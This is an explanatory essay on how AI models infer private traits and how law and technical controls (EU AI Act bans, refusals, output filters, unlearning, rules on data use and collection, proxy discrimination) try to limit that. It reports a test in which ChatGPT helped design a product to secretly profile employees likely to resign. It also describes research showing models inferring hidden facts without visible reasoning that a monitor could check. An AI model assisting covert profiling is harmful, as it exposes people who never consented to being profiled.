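The EU's AI Act bans some inferences rather than requiring companies to justify them. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers selling such a system as well as using it.

The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices, posture or the way a person types, although the article doesn't mention such data. The ban therefore doesn't cover software that infers an employee's mood from the words of her emails. Pain and fatigue aren't emotions under the Act, so a system that warns a tired driver is allowed. A system that detects a smile is also allowed, if it doesn't infer that the person is happy.

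In other respects, the ban is strict under the guidelines. Job applicants count as being in the workplace. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses but doesn't allow an employer to monitor stress or burnout. The ban stops a call center from tracking its agents' anger but not its customers'. Outside work and education, the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk. Barczentewicz reports that the duties for such systems now start on December 2, 2027.

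Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban doesn't cover labeling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, for instance to check that training photos include people of different races. It also exempts categorizing biometric data in law enforcement. The Act's definition of a biometric categorization system leaves out features that are a technically necessary part of another service, such as a filter that shows shoppers how glasses would look on them.

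Health, age and sex are missing from the list, so a company could build a system to detect illness in a voice without breaching this article, although the GDPR would still restrict it. The larger gap is that the ban covers only biometric data. It would cover a tool that infers sexual orientation from a face, as Wang and Kosinski's model attempted, but not one that infers it from Facebook Likes or infers religion from a shopping history. Nor would it cover AutoProfiler, which profiles people from their posts. The experiments suggest that text is now the better source for most traits, so the two bans mostly cover methods whose results are doubtful or disputed. Those doubts are a good reason to keep the methods away from employees, but the bans leave most of what language models can infer to the GDPR.

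Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators have had the power to impose these fines since August 2025, though several countries were late in naming an authority. No regulator appears to have announced a fine under either ban. The best-known European penalty for emotion recognition came under the GDPR in 2022, when Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints, more than €600,000, for using AI to assess customers' emotions in recorded calls. The AI Act's workplace ban wouldn't have protected those customers.

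### Inferences that nobody displays

A ban on an inference, or a right of access to it, is easiest to enforce when the inference is stored under a label, such as a database column for "pregnant", but modern systems often don't need one. A recommender may learn that people who buy unscented lotion tend to buy prams a few months later, and suggest prams to them, without representing pregnancy as a separate fact. An access request would then return a list of suggested products. In *Schrems v Meta*, the ads likewise came from an analysis of interests, not from a stored label for sexual orientation.

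Whether such a system has made an inference depends on the law. Colorado's definition requires that the company use the conclusion to indicate a trait, which a pram recommendation arguably doesn't do. In the European cases, the deciding factor is what the data can reveal, so the lack of a label is a weaker defense, though someone still has to notice the inference. American claimants must also show a court a concrete injury, and *Your Digital Doppelgänger* (2026) points out that inferences shape outcomes quietly, without a clear moment of harm.

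Ogbogu (2026) argues in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* that companies should audit what their models can infer, because rights to see and delete records don't cover conclusions that were never stored. An audit of a general-purpose model would predictably find that it, like its competitors, can infer a home town from a remark about a hook turn, but would not show whether a company has used that ability on anyone. An audit of a finished product would be more informative. For example, if a bank's assistant is supposed to answer questions about cards, a regulator can test whether its answers change when a customer's messages hint at an illness.

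Examining a model's internal activity can reveal inferences about a user that don't appear in its answers. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal activity of an open Llama model while it talked to simulated users. They used these classifiers to read the model's estimates of a user's age, gender, education and social class, though the model had not stated them. When they altered the estimates, the model's answers changed too, which is evidence that it was using the information.

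The method needs access to the model's internal workings, which a customer doesn't have and a regulator would have to demand. The investigator must also know which trait to look for and have examples to train the classifier on. Failing to find the trait is only weak evidence that the model didn't infer it, because the model may represent the trait in a form the classifier can't read. If an employee puts a customer's file into an ordinary chatbot and reads the answer without saving it, the inference remains only in the employee's memory and the provider's logs.

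## Controls built into models and services

The company that runs the employee's chatbot is better placed than a regulator to prevent that inference, because the customer's file and the answer both pass through its servers. It can train the model to refuse such requests, filter the answers, ban profiling in its terms of use and close the accounts of people who break them. It can also try to remove knowledge from the model. These controls can work even if the user obtained the file lawfully, but the company first has to recognize the request or the answer as an invasion of privacy.

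### Refusals

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it further on examples of requests it should decline. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its underlying ability in place. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MultiPriv*, measured the two separately. They invented 40 people, gave each of them ten images and a written profile, and asked models to connect them, for example by deciding whether two pictures belonged to the same person, or by working from a face to a location and then to an identity. The table shows five of the more than 50 models they tested. A refusal counts as a failure in the last column.

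| Model | Access | Refused | Correct when it answered | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Hosted | 45% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Hosted | 39% | 92% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Hosted | 4% | 87% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL (Alibaba) | Downloadable | 1% | 88% | 87% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Downloadable | 0% | 85% | 84% |

GPT-5 gave about half as many correct answers as Qwen3-VL, and almost all of the difference came from refusals. Its 91% accuracy on the questions it answered might not hold for those it refused, which could have been harder. GPT-5 refused more often when it reasoned more, from 30% of the tasks at its lowest reasoning setting to 68% at its highest, while the reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL got more answers right. Better reasoning can therefore strengthen or weaken this protection, depending on how the developer trained the model. All of these models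 date from 2025 or earlier.

Refusals can also be inconsistent. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) describes a test in which image models received the same photo and editing instruction five times. OpenAI's GPT sometimes refused and sometimes complied. Its refusal rate also differed between instructions that mentioned gay people and those that mentioned straight people.

For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) tested ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026 with 55 plainly worded requests for help with surveillance. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of them (60%). It helped with 6 of 7 requests about physical systems such as camera networks, but only 2 of 7 about automated monitoring. In one answer, it described a product that would secretly estimate which employees were likely to resign or file a complaint, and added a note about legal compliance.

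The 60% figure applies only to this set of requests, which Hussain designed to cover many kinds of surveillance, not to represent what people usually ask. Each request went to ChatGPT only once, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which model answered. Some of the help was probably appropriate, since a transport authority has lawful reasons to plan a camera network. The employee-profiling answer is harder to defend because secrecy was part of the request.

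A model can base a refusal only on its input, and the same question may come from a stalker or from someone looking for a lost relative. Profiling can also consist of steps that each look harmless, so Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can block it. Their results don't show how much refusals help. In their test on interviews with scientists, the agent named nobody in 22 of 33 cases, but that count combines refusals with cases where the agent declined to guess.

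### Filters and privacy instructions

An output filter is a separate program that checks an answer before the user sees it. It works well on information with a fixed form, such as a phone number, but an inference can come from ordinary words.

A filter that blocks words naming a trait can miss replies that reveal it indirectly. In their test of AI assistants, Huang and colleagues counted a reply as naming a trait if it contained a word from a prepared list, such as "diabetic" or "T1D" for type 1 diabetes. A filter using the same list would have blocked none of the replies that GPT-6.1-Sol wrote under instructions to protect privacy, yet the model reading them still had the trait among its top three guesses in 25% of cases. The clues were phrases such as "low-sodium option" or a request for no caffeine after 3 p.m. Blocking those phrases too would interfere with people who need to make such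 requests.

The privacy instruction was more useful. It reduced correct first guesses from 54% to 24% for DeepSeek's model and from 60% to 33% for Meta's, but only from 17% to 13% for Google's. It also did little harm to the assistants' work, as the share of replies that met all of the user's stated requirements fell by at most 2.3 percentage points. A developer can add such an instruction in minutes, so there is little reason to leave it out, even though it doesn't solve the problem.

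Filters meant to protect particular people have another drawback. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that a service may have to keep the information it is supposed to hide so that it can recognize it. For example, to stop a chatbot from revealing that a certain man has HIV, the filter might need a record of his name and diagnosis. The EU governments' proposal to keep sensitive data that can't be deleted out of a model's outputs would have this problem.

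### Usage policies and account monitoring

Providers' terms of use forbid some uses that their models don't refuse. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit classifying people by their behavior or personal traits, including by profiling them or inferring sensitive attributes. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 bans using biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion. The employee-profiling product would probably have broken OpenAI's rule, but ChatGPT helped to design it. When a model doesn't refuse a prohibited use, the rule has an effect only if the provider notices the use and acts on it.

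In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. According to the OpenAI report that Hussain cites, the tool was meant to identify human rights demonstrations and send the findings to Chinese authorities. By the time of the ban, the operators had already received help with the code. Outsiders can't tell how many similar accounts OpenAI missed.

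To find such accounts, a provider has to examine what its users write. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, so searching for privacy violations also exposes private information. When profiling attempts are rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent conversations. Suppose that 100 out of a hypothetical million conversations are attempts to profile someone, and that a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 90 real attempts and 9,999 innocent conversations. If employees review every flagged conversation, more than 99% of the conversations they read will be innocent.

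A provider can reduce this intrusion by looking for patterns across an account, such as hundreds of requests to summarize different strangers' posts, before anyone reads its messages. But it then has to keep records for longer. A service that immediately deletes every conversation protects its users' privacy better but is less likely to notice what they do to other people.

### Removing knowledge from a model

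Developers may also try to make a model forget, which researchers call unlearning. Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals of unlearning, removal and suppression. Removal aims to eliminate the influence of certain training data on the model's weights. Suppression aims to stop the model, or the service around it, from producing certain content, even though the knowledge may still be in the weights.

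Removing a person's data from a model is difficult because, unlike a database, a model has no separate entry for each person. The surest method is to train a new model without that data, which is usually far too expensive to repeat for every request. California gives companies 45 days, extendable to 90, to answer a deletion request. Most unlearning methods for generative AI therefore aim to suppress unwanted answers, which makes those answers less likely but still possible.

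Suppose a patient asks a developer to delete her posts from a health forum, and the developer trains a new model without them. This solves her problem if she objected to her words being used without her consent. But if someone gives the new model her age, address and a few other facts, it may still infer her illness from what it learned about similar patients. Bogen and colleagues describe essentially this case. If the developer blocks answers about her instead of retraining, users of the service won't see her diagnosis. But her posts still shape the model, and the block may not apply to a copy that runs elsewhere.

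The law can accept suppressing information without deleting it. In 2019 the EU Court of Justice held that Google had to hide certain search results about a person from users in the EU, but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. A search engine does this by hiding a known link to a known page, whereas a chatbot can express the same conclusion about a person in countless ways, including some that appear in no document.

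Even if a developer deletes every statement of a fact from the training data, a model may piece it together from hints. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". No document named the hidden places, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometers from them. The model could still identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. It did this without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning, so a person monitoring its answers would not have seen how it reached the conclusion.

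The models did better than chance in all five of the paper's tasks, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in every comparison. But the results were unreliable, especially for smaller models and complex patterns. The city test gave the model about 5,000 training examples for each hidden place. A private person's illness rarely leaves that many precise clues, so the experiment shows that a model can recover hidden information this way, but it doesn't show that this is common.

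A follow-up, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), tested whether a model could link separate facts from its training. GPT-4o learned descriptions of fictional chatbots and could then work out which one had produced sample answers, but the smaller GPT-4o mini could not. This fits the earlier finding that stronger models do better, although the effect did not appear for every behavior tested.

Researchers have since tried to delete related information that could reveal a removed fact. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning superficial if a model loses a fact but retains others that logically imply it. Deep unlearning also removes enough of those other facts that the first can't be deduced from what remains. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, illustrate the difference with Harry Potter. A model may lose the fact that Ron and Ginny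 Weasley are siblings but retain the fact that they have the same parents.

Researchers tried to remove 100 facts about the novels' characters from each of two open models. The table gives results for one of their five unlearning methods. The forgetting score measures how thoroughly the model has lost the facts from which someone could deduce the target fact. A score of 1 means that the target can no longer be deduced in any known way. The other columns show how many of the model's answers about related facts stayed the same.

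| What the researchers removed | Qwen3.5-27B: forgetting | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma 4 31B: forgetting | Gemma 4 31B: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Targets and selected supporting facts | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

Removing all the supporting facts nearly eliminated the routes to the targets but badly damaged Gemma's other knowledge. The selective version worked well on Qwen but only partly on Gemma, and it became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score across the five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, and a large provider could face far more than 200 deletion requests. The score measures which supporting facts survive, not whether the model combines them, so it may overstate the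 remaining risk.

Family relationships are also an easy case because each one can be inferred from a few specific facts. But a model that infers pregnancy from a shopping list relies on general knowledge about what pregnant women buy. To remove that ability, a developer would have to delete knowledge that midwives, shops and pregnant women want the model to have.

### What users want to control

People whose data an assistant holds don't necessarily want it to stop making inferences. Monteiro and colleagues had 18 regular ChatGPT users rate 215 inferences the researchers' software drew from the users' chat histories. Each participant chose about half of the inferences they rated, and the software added others it classified as especially sensitive.

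On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their interest at 4.3 on average and how upset they felt at 1.7. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, which had an average comfort rating of 1.7, compared with 4.8 for those that were neither.

Participants did not welcome every accurate inference. They considered 166 of the inferences accurate but thought 23 of these were not useful for the system to know. One participant, for example, felt that an inference related to gender identity was a bit of a violation, especially in the current political climate. Other inferences caused discomfort because they were wrong. One participant had pasted a job advertisement into a chat, and the software treated a detail in it as a fact about that participant.

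Comfort also varied with who would use the inference. The average rating was 3.75 for the AI provider, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for third-party tools that act on the user's behalf. Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, such as advertisers using an inference to target ads, so the study can't separate discomfort with the recipient from discomfort with the purpose. Participants were mostly young, familiar with AI and willing to have software analyze their chats, so other users may well be less comfortable.

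Monteiro and colleagues propose controls at three points. When a service forms an inference, it would show the user the conclusion and the messages it was based on. She could then accept or reject the conclusion before the service used it in later chats. While the service keeps the inference, she could correct it, restrict its use or let it expire. Before the service shared it, she would approve each recipient and purpose separately. In the earlier example, Alice asks for help with a sick-leave email, and the service might conclude that she feels under pressure to work while ill. She could let that conclusion expire once she has sent the email, or allow the assistant to use it for scheduling but not pass it to an advertiser.

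This would be better than a single switch for all personalization, because it distinguishes a false inference from a true one that reaches the wrong people. But the first control can't prevent an inference, since the service has to make it before Alice can reject it. If her messages remain in the history, the model can reach the same conclusion again unless the service keeps a record of what she rejected, which means storing the inference she wanted removed. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that frequent requests for approval could also become a burden. The model may also draw conclusions about Alice's manager, who would not see the controls because they are available only to the account holder.

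### Hosted and downloadable models

Most of these controls depend on a provider that sits between the user and the model. The provider of a hosted service can change what the model refuses overnight, filter its answers and close accounts. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer sees neither the requests nor the answers and can't take the model back. The developer can still train the model to refuse before release, but the person who holds the weights can change the model, and a license that bans profiling is hard to enforce when nobody can observe how the model is used.

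Hosting alone doesn't guarantee protection, however. In Sun and colleagues' test, Google's hosted model refused only 4% of the tasks, hardly more than the downloadable models did. People also don't need a large data center to use downloadable models for this purpose. A version of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion weights, small enough for a good laptop, scored 87%, the same as the version with 32 billion. A hosted model's refusals therefore stop only users who don't know about the alternatives or find them inconvenient. That group probably includes many casual snoops, but not data brokers or governments.

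The law can still bind a company that runs a downloaded model. *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work* (Hahn and Alva, 2026) says that regulators hold any organization that builds, buys or deploys AI responsible for how it uses personal data. Hahn and Alva want these organizations to turn their stated purposes into technical limits on which records, memories and tools an AI agent can reach, and to keep enough information to reconstruct what the agent did. For example, a bank could block its card-support agent from seeing customers' payment histories. This limits what the agent can infer whichever model the bank uses, but it depends on the bank wanting to comply or expecting an inspection.

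Downloadable models also have a privacy advantage. Someone who asks a model on her own laptop about a lump in her breast reveals nothing to a provider. But a provider also can't see when a man uses such a model to work out where his former partner lives.

Websites that host public posts can use controls that don't depend on the model. Lermen and colleagues suggest that these sites limit how fast programs can download user data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. These measures would make it harder to profile thousands of users at once, but would do little for one person whose posts a stalker can copy by hand, or for posts that someone has already collected.

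## Rules on decisions made with inferences

A law that forbids insurers to charge customers more for being ill applies whether the information came from a form the customer filled in, a data broker or a model's guess based on her shopping. Such rules seem well suited to a time when organizations can easily infer what they did not collect. Some scientists, executives and lawyers have argued that privacy law should focus more on what organizations do with data and less on what they collect.

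### The case for regulating use

*Big Data and Privacy* (2014) is the best-known version. It was written by PCAST, a council of scientists and executives that advised President Barack Obama. PCAST recommended that policymakers focus on "actual uses" of data, meaning events that can harm a person or group. It argued mainly that nobody can tell at the time of collection what a dataset will reveal, because the inference may depend on a second dataset or an algorithm not yet invented. Limits strict enough to prevent every such inference would also block medical research and ordinary commerce. PCAST also doubted that the law could target "mere inference", since outsiders can't see an analysis that nobody publishes or acts on. It accepted limits on collection only in plainly private settings, such as when someone's health is measured.

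Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft's chief executive, and Eric Schmidt, Google's chairman, sat on the PCAST working group. Mundie had already argued in *Foreign Affairs* for controlling how data is used. Under his proposal, every piece of personal data would travel in a digital "wrapper" that controlled how programs could use it, and regulators would register and audit the organizations that used such data. Landau (2015) explains that controlling use was gaining support because, when companies gather many small pieces of data, notices make little sense and people face too many complex choices to give meaningful consent.

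Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, partly agrees with them. He argues that the law can't decide how much protection data need by looking at the data alone, and that protection should be proportionate to harm and risk. For example, a home address isn't sensitive data under the GDPR, but it can be deadly if a violent former partner learns it. Solove applies this test to collection and transfer as well as use, so under his approach a company could still break the law by collecting data that are dangerous to hold.

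His approach avoids the problem that almost any data may count as sensitive once the law recognizes inferences. But someone, usually the company that wants the data, has to estimate the risk in advance. The company would have to predict what future models could infer from the data, which PCAST said nobody could do.

### The case for keeping limits on collection

*Data Minding*, a reply to Mundie in *Foreign Affairs*, makes the simplest objection, that organizations can't abuse or lose data they never had. Remedies after the fact are often too late, and most privacy breaches never come to light. It also notes that people had proposed data wrappers many times over the previous decade with little success.

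Nissenbaum (2017), in *Deregulating Collection*, calls the view she opposes "big data exceptionalism". She is suspicious of how well it suits the dominant companies, and argues that its supporters exaggerate what the public would lose if the law limited collection. Schneier (2014), in *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions*, describes the campaign as business lobbying. He suspects that companies expect to loosen limits on use gradually once they have the data. The fact that businesses promoted the idea doesn't show that PCAST was wrong about the technology.

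Nissenbaum's deeper argument is that holding data gives a company or government power over people "even if they don't exercise it", as she said in a lecture reported in The Brown Daily Herald's *NYU professor questions big data collection* (2016). She borrows the idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines domination as one person's ability to interfere in another's affairs. A strict and well-enforced decision rule would reduce that power by stopping the holder from acting arbitrarily. But her argument also extends to information that can be easily inferred. A shop with a customer's receipts and access to a language model can find out at any time whether she is probably pregnant, so it has this power even before it runs the model.

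In *Comments on PCAST Report*, the lawyer Chris Hoofnagle (2014) doubts that regulators can enforce limits on data use. Drawing on experience with privacy lawsuits, he reports that companies often couldn't identify which employees had seen customer data, let alone what they had done with it. Companies have also argued, with mixed success, that restrictions on using information violate their right to free speech. The credit agency Trans Union failed to overturn limits on selling its data for marketing, but in 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing drugs. Hoofnagle thinks that limits on collection avoid this free-speech problem, though American courts have protected some kinds of collection too, such as filming the police.

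His main evidence is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which lists the purposes for which companies may use a credit report. In a study with the Federal Trade Commission, 26% of about 1,000 consumers found errors serious enough to affect their credit scores, and 5% could get cheaper credit once the credit agencies had corrected the mistakes. In 2000 the commission sued the three largest agencies for leaving more than a million calls unanswered. The statute's most effective provision may be the requirement that agencies delete disputed information they can't verify. It works like a limit on collection, because it led agencies to largely stop gathering gossip about drinking habits and unmarried couples.

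This record shows that a law regulating data use can leave people with unresponsive companies and inaccurate files. It doesn't show that limiting collection would have worked better, because Hoofnagle has no similar credit market with such limits for comparison.

### What cheap inference changes

PCAST was right that data often turns out to be sensitive only after it is collected, but that is also a reason to keep less of it. PCAST concluded too quickly that limits on collection achieve little. The Dutch fertility contest showed that other data can't always replace a missing answer.

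Limits on use have also become harder to enforce in one respect. PCAST pictured one company collecting data, a second analyzing them and a third buying the result, a sale that regulators could watch. Today a personnel manager can paste an applicant's posts into a chatbot, read that she probably has a chronic illness and reject her within minutes. A wrapper on the data might stop the manager's own software from making the inference, but the wrapper would be lost if the manager retyped the text or photographed the screen.

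Decision rules are therefore easiest to enforce where an organization makes many similar decisions and keeps records of them, as banks and insurers do.

### Automated decisions in Europe and California

Article 22, the GDPR's main rule on decisions, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a statute allows it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data.

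The word "solely" seems to let a bank avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in *SCHUFA* (December 2023). SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have had nobody to ask how the score was calculated, since the lender didn't know and SCHUFA claimed it had made no decision.

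*SCHUFA* therefore applies a rule about decisions to an inference, before anyone refuses a loan. But it covers only scores that effectively determine the outcome. If a lender really weighs the score against other evidence, Article 22 doesn't apply.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the company actually used her data to reach the result. Giving her a complex formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome, for instance that she would have passed with two more years at the same address. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides what she may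 see.

California's privacy regulator adopted its own rules in 2025, and companies that already use automated systems for important decisions must comply by January 1, 2027.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | California |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Systems that decide without meaningful human involvement, including scores that others rely on heavily | Systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making |
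| Decisions covered | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | Finance and lending, housing, education, work and pay, health care |
| Starting point | Forbidden, with three exceptions | Allowed after notice, usually with a right to opt out |
| Explanation | How the company used the person's data to reach the result | How the system works and what it decided about the person |

In California, a human reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, examine it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A clerk who approves every output without examining it doesn't meet this standard. But a company can avoid the rules by giving a competent manager the final say, even if an inferred illness influences the manager. California's list of covered decisions also leaves out advertising.

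### Prices set for one person

A shop that charges a customer a few euros more for vitamins because it thinks she is pregnant makes a decision about her, but the effect is too small for most of these rules to apply, including Article 22. Guidelines that EU regulators adopted in 2018 suggest that Article 22 could cover a personalized price if it were high enough to shut someone out of a product or service.

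Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring disclosure. Since May 2022, EU law has required online sellers to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalize a price. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Companies face penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. A retailers' association argued that the notice violated its members' right to free speech, but a federal judge dismissed the case.

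A customer who reads the notice can shop elsewhere, but she still doesn't know which data the shop used, what it inferred or what other people pay. She can't tell whether her price reflects a pregnancy or a discount for regular customers. Sellers can also use an inference without personalizing any price. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff described a hypothetical store that identifies someone as a new parent and shows her expensive baby thermometers first. Each thermometer could cost the same for everyone. Legislators in several American states have proposed banning some personalized prices, which would protect customers who never read notices. But a ban limited to prices also wouldn't cover how a store chooses which products to show first.

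### Two rules for genetic information

The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 restricts both the acquisition and the use of genetic information, which covers genetic tests and family medical history. PCAST cited it as a law against harmful consequences, because it bars employers from using genetic information in decisions about jobs and health insurers from using it to set premiums or refuse coverage. With some exceptions, the act also bars employers from requesting, requiring or buying genetic information, and health insurers from doing so for underwriting.

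The limit on acquisition makes the limit on use easier to enforce. A rejected applicant can rarely prove that an employer turned her down because her mother had Huntington's disease, since the employer can give other reasons. She can much more easily prove that the application form asked about her mother's health. The limit on use covers information the employer learns anyway. A manager who overhears the applicant talking about her mother's disease hasn't broken the law, but isn't allowed to act on it.

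In one Georgia case, an employer broke only the first rule. A grocery distributor asked two warehouse employees for DNA samples to find out who was leaving feces in the building. The tests cleared both men, and the company took no action against them based on the results. A jury still awarded them more than $2 million in 2015 because the request itself was unlawful. A rule covering only decisions would not have entitled them to damages.

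The act's definition of genetic information may not cover some inferences about health. Federal regulations treat an internet search that is likely to turn up genetic information as a request for it, so an employer may not use a chatbot to search an applicant's posts for her relatives' illnesses. But if a model estimates her own cancer risk from her shopping, without using a genetic test or family history, the estimate arguably isn't genetic information. The act also doesn't cover life insurance, so a life insurer could use even genetic test results unless state law forbids it.

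### How a model rebuilds a forbidden trait

Decision rules often forbid an organization to consider a trait such as race or marital status. Even if the organization deletes the trait from its data to comply, a model will tend to use permitted data as a proxy for it when the trait helps predict the outcome. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz call this proxy discrimination, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

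Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers, 200 of whom were separated or divorced. In that group, 20% failed to repay, compared with 5% of the others (these numbers are invented). American law forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status, so the lender deletes marital status from its records, but it keeps a field that shows who recently closed a joint bank account.

| | Separated or divorced | Others | Failed to repay |
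|---|---|---|---|
| Closed a joint account | 160 | 80 | 36 of 240 (15%) |
| Did not | 40 | 720 | 44 of 760 (6%) |

If the lender rejects everyone whose estimated risk is above 10%, it rejects everyone in the first row. If new applicants resemble past borrowers, that includes 80% of the separated and divorced applicants and 10% of the others. Deleting the joint-account field as well would help only until the model began using another sign of separation or divorce, such as a change of address. A better model that combined many signs might correctly identify 190 of the 200 separated and divorced people and misclassify only 16 of the others, which would make the deletion almost pointless.

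In this example, closing an account predicts failure to repay only because it correlates with marital status. Whether or not they had closed an account, 20% of separated and divorced borrowers failed to repay, compared with 5% of other borrowers. An auditor can see this only by splitting the records by marital status. Without that field, the auditor sees that people who closed an account failed to repay more than twice as often, which looks like a sound business reason to reject them.

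The deleted field could also have prevented the problem. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed in 2011 that developers include the protected trait when they train a model, so that the model doesn't attribute the trait's effect to proxies. The lender then scores every applicant as if they had the average mix of the trait. Here everyone would get the same estimated risk of 8%. The lender would lose some accuracy because it would no longer judge people by marital status.

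Another solution is to list the facts that an organization may use. American health insurers that sell individual policies may vary premiums only by age, area, tobacco use and whether the policy covers a family. They therefore may not use an inferred pregnancy to set those premiums, however accurate the inference is. Such a list works when lawmakers can agree on a few acceptable factors, but a lender limited to four facts would make many more mistakes about who will repay.

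### Auditors who need the missing data

Data minimization can make it harder to check for discrimination. American mortgage lenders must collect applicants' race and sex and report them to the government, but the law generally bars other lenders from asking. When federal authorities investigated Ally's car loans for discrimination, they had to infer each borrower's probable race from their surname and address. Ally agreed in 2013 to pay $98 million.

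An audit based on estimated traits can understate or exaggerate discrimination, depending on which people are mislabeled. Suppose the auditor of the lender above correctly labels 80% of the separated and divorced applicants and wrongly gives that label to 10% of the others. If these errors are unrelated to the joint accounts, the auditor will find rejection rates of 57% and 14%, although the true rates are 80% and 10%. If the auditor instead guesses marital status from the joint accounts themselves, the rates will appear to be 100% and 0%.

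As a compromise, the EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Developers must restrict access to the sensitive data, may not pass it on and must delete it once the bias is corrected. A lender could go further and have an outside auditor hold the sensitive field, so that the staff who approve loans never see it. Limits on use and access would then protect data that a strict limit on collection would have kept the lender from gathering. In the United States, an executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unintentional discrimination, so lenders there have less reason to run such audits.

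### Harm without a decision

Many harms from inference involve no decision about a loan, job or price. If a family learns of a pregnancy from a coupon, the exposure matters even though the shop's decision to send the coupon was trivial. Hoofnagle cites Edward Snowden's allegation that National Security Agency employees passed around intimate pictures the agency had intercepted. Nobody made an official decision about the people in them. Hoofnagle asks whether sharing the pictures this way would even count as a use, because PCAST separated analysis from use.

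PCAST's definition includes harmful acts by individuals, so it could cover some of these cases. A criminal law against stalking is a rule on use in this broad sense. But most data protection law wouldn't apply to a man who uses a chatbot to work out where his former partner lives. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, and Article 22 doesn't apply because he makes no automated decision about her. The police can act once he follows or threatens her, but by then she has lost the safety of a secret address.

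Manipulation is harder to define. A company that infers from someone's messages that he is short of money can show him advertisements for expensive loans on the evenings when he seems most worried, but he still makes the decision to borrow. EU regulators give a similar example in their guidelines and suggest that such targeting could have a significant enough effect for Article 22 to apply, though they expect that most targeted advertising won't. The AI Act separately bans manipulative systems that cause significant harm. That ban could help him if he ends up in serious debt, but he would have to connect his loan to an inference he never saw.

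Brookman and Hans (2013), in *Why Collection Matters*, argue that people have a legitimate interest in whether their data is collected, whatever happens to it later. One reason is self-censorship. Someone who fears what an insurer might infer may stop searching for information about depression, even if the law forbids the insurer to use that inference and the insurer obeys. A decision rule can reassure her only if she knows about it and trusts the authorities to enforce it.

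## Government surveillance with purchased data

Rules on decisions seldom protect people from intelligence agencies, which can study someone for years without making any decision that the person could learn of or contest. In the United States, the main protection is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Officials generally need a warrant to conduct a "search" for evidence of a crime, and a judge may issue one only if there is probable cause to expect evidence in a particular place. Courts apply this rule mainly to how officials acquire information, and have said much less about what officials may infer from information they already hold.

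### When many records add up to a search

In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled on the case of Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner suspected of dealing drugs. For 28 days, police had used a GPS device to track a Jeep he drove. Every trip was on public roads, where anyone could have seen it. The court still found that the tracking was a search, because nobody would have observed all the trips and together they revealed far more than any one of them. Lawyers call this reasoning the mosaic argument. In an example much like Target's, the court noted that a single visit to a gynecologist reveals little about a woman, but a visit to a baby supply store a few weeks later suggests that she is pregnant.

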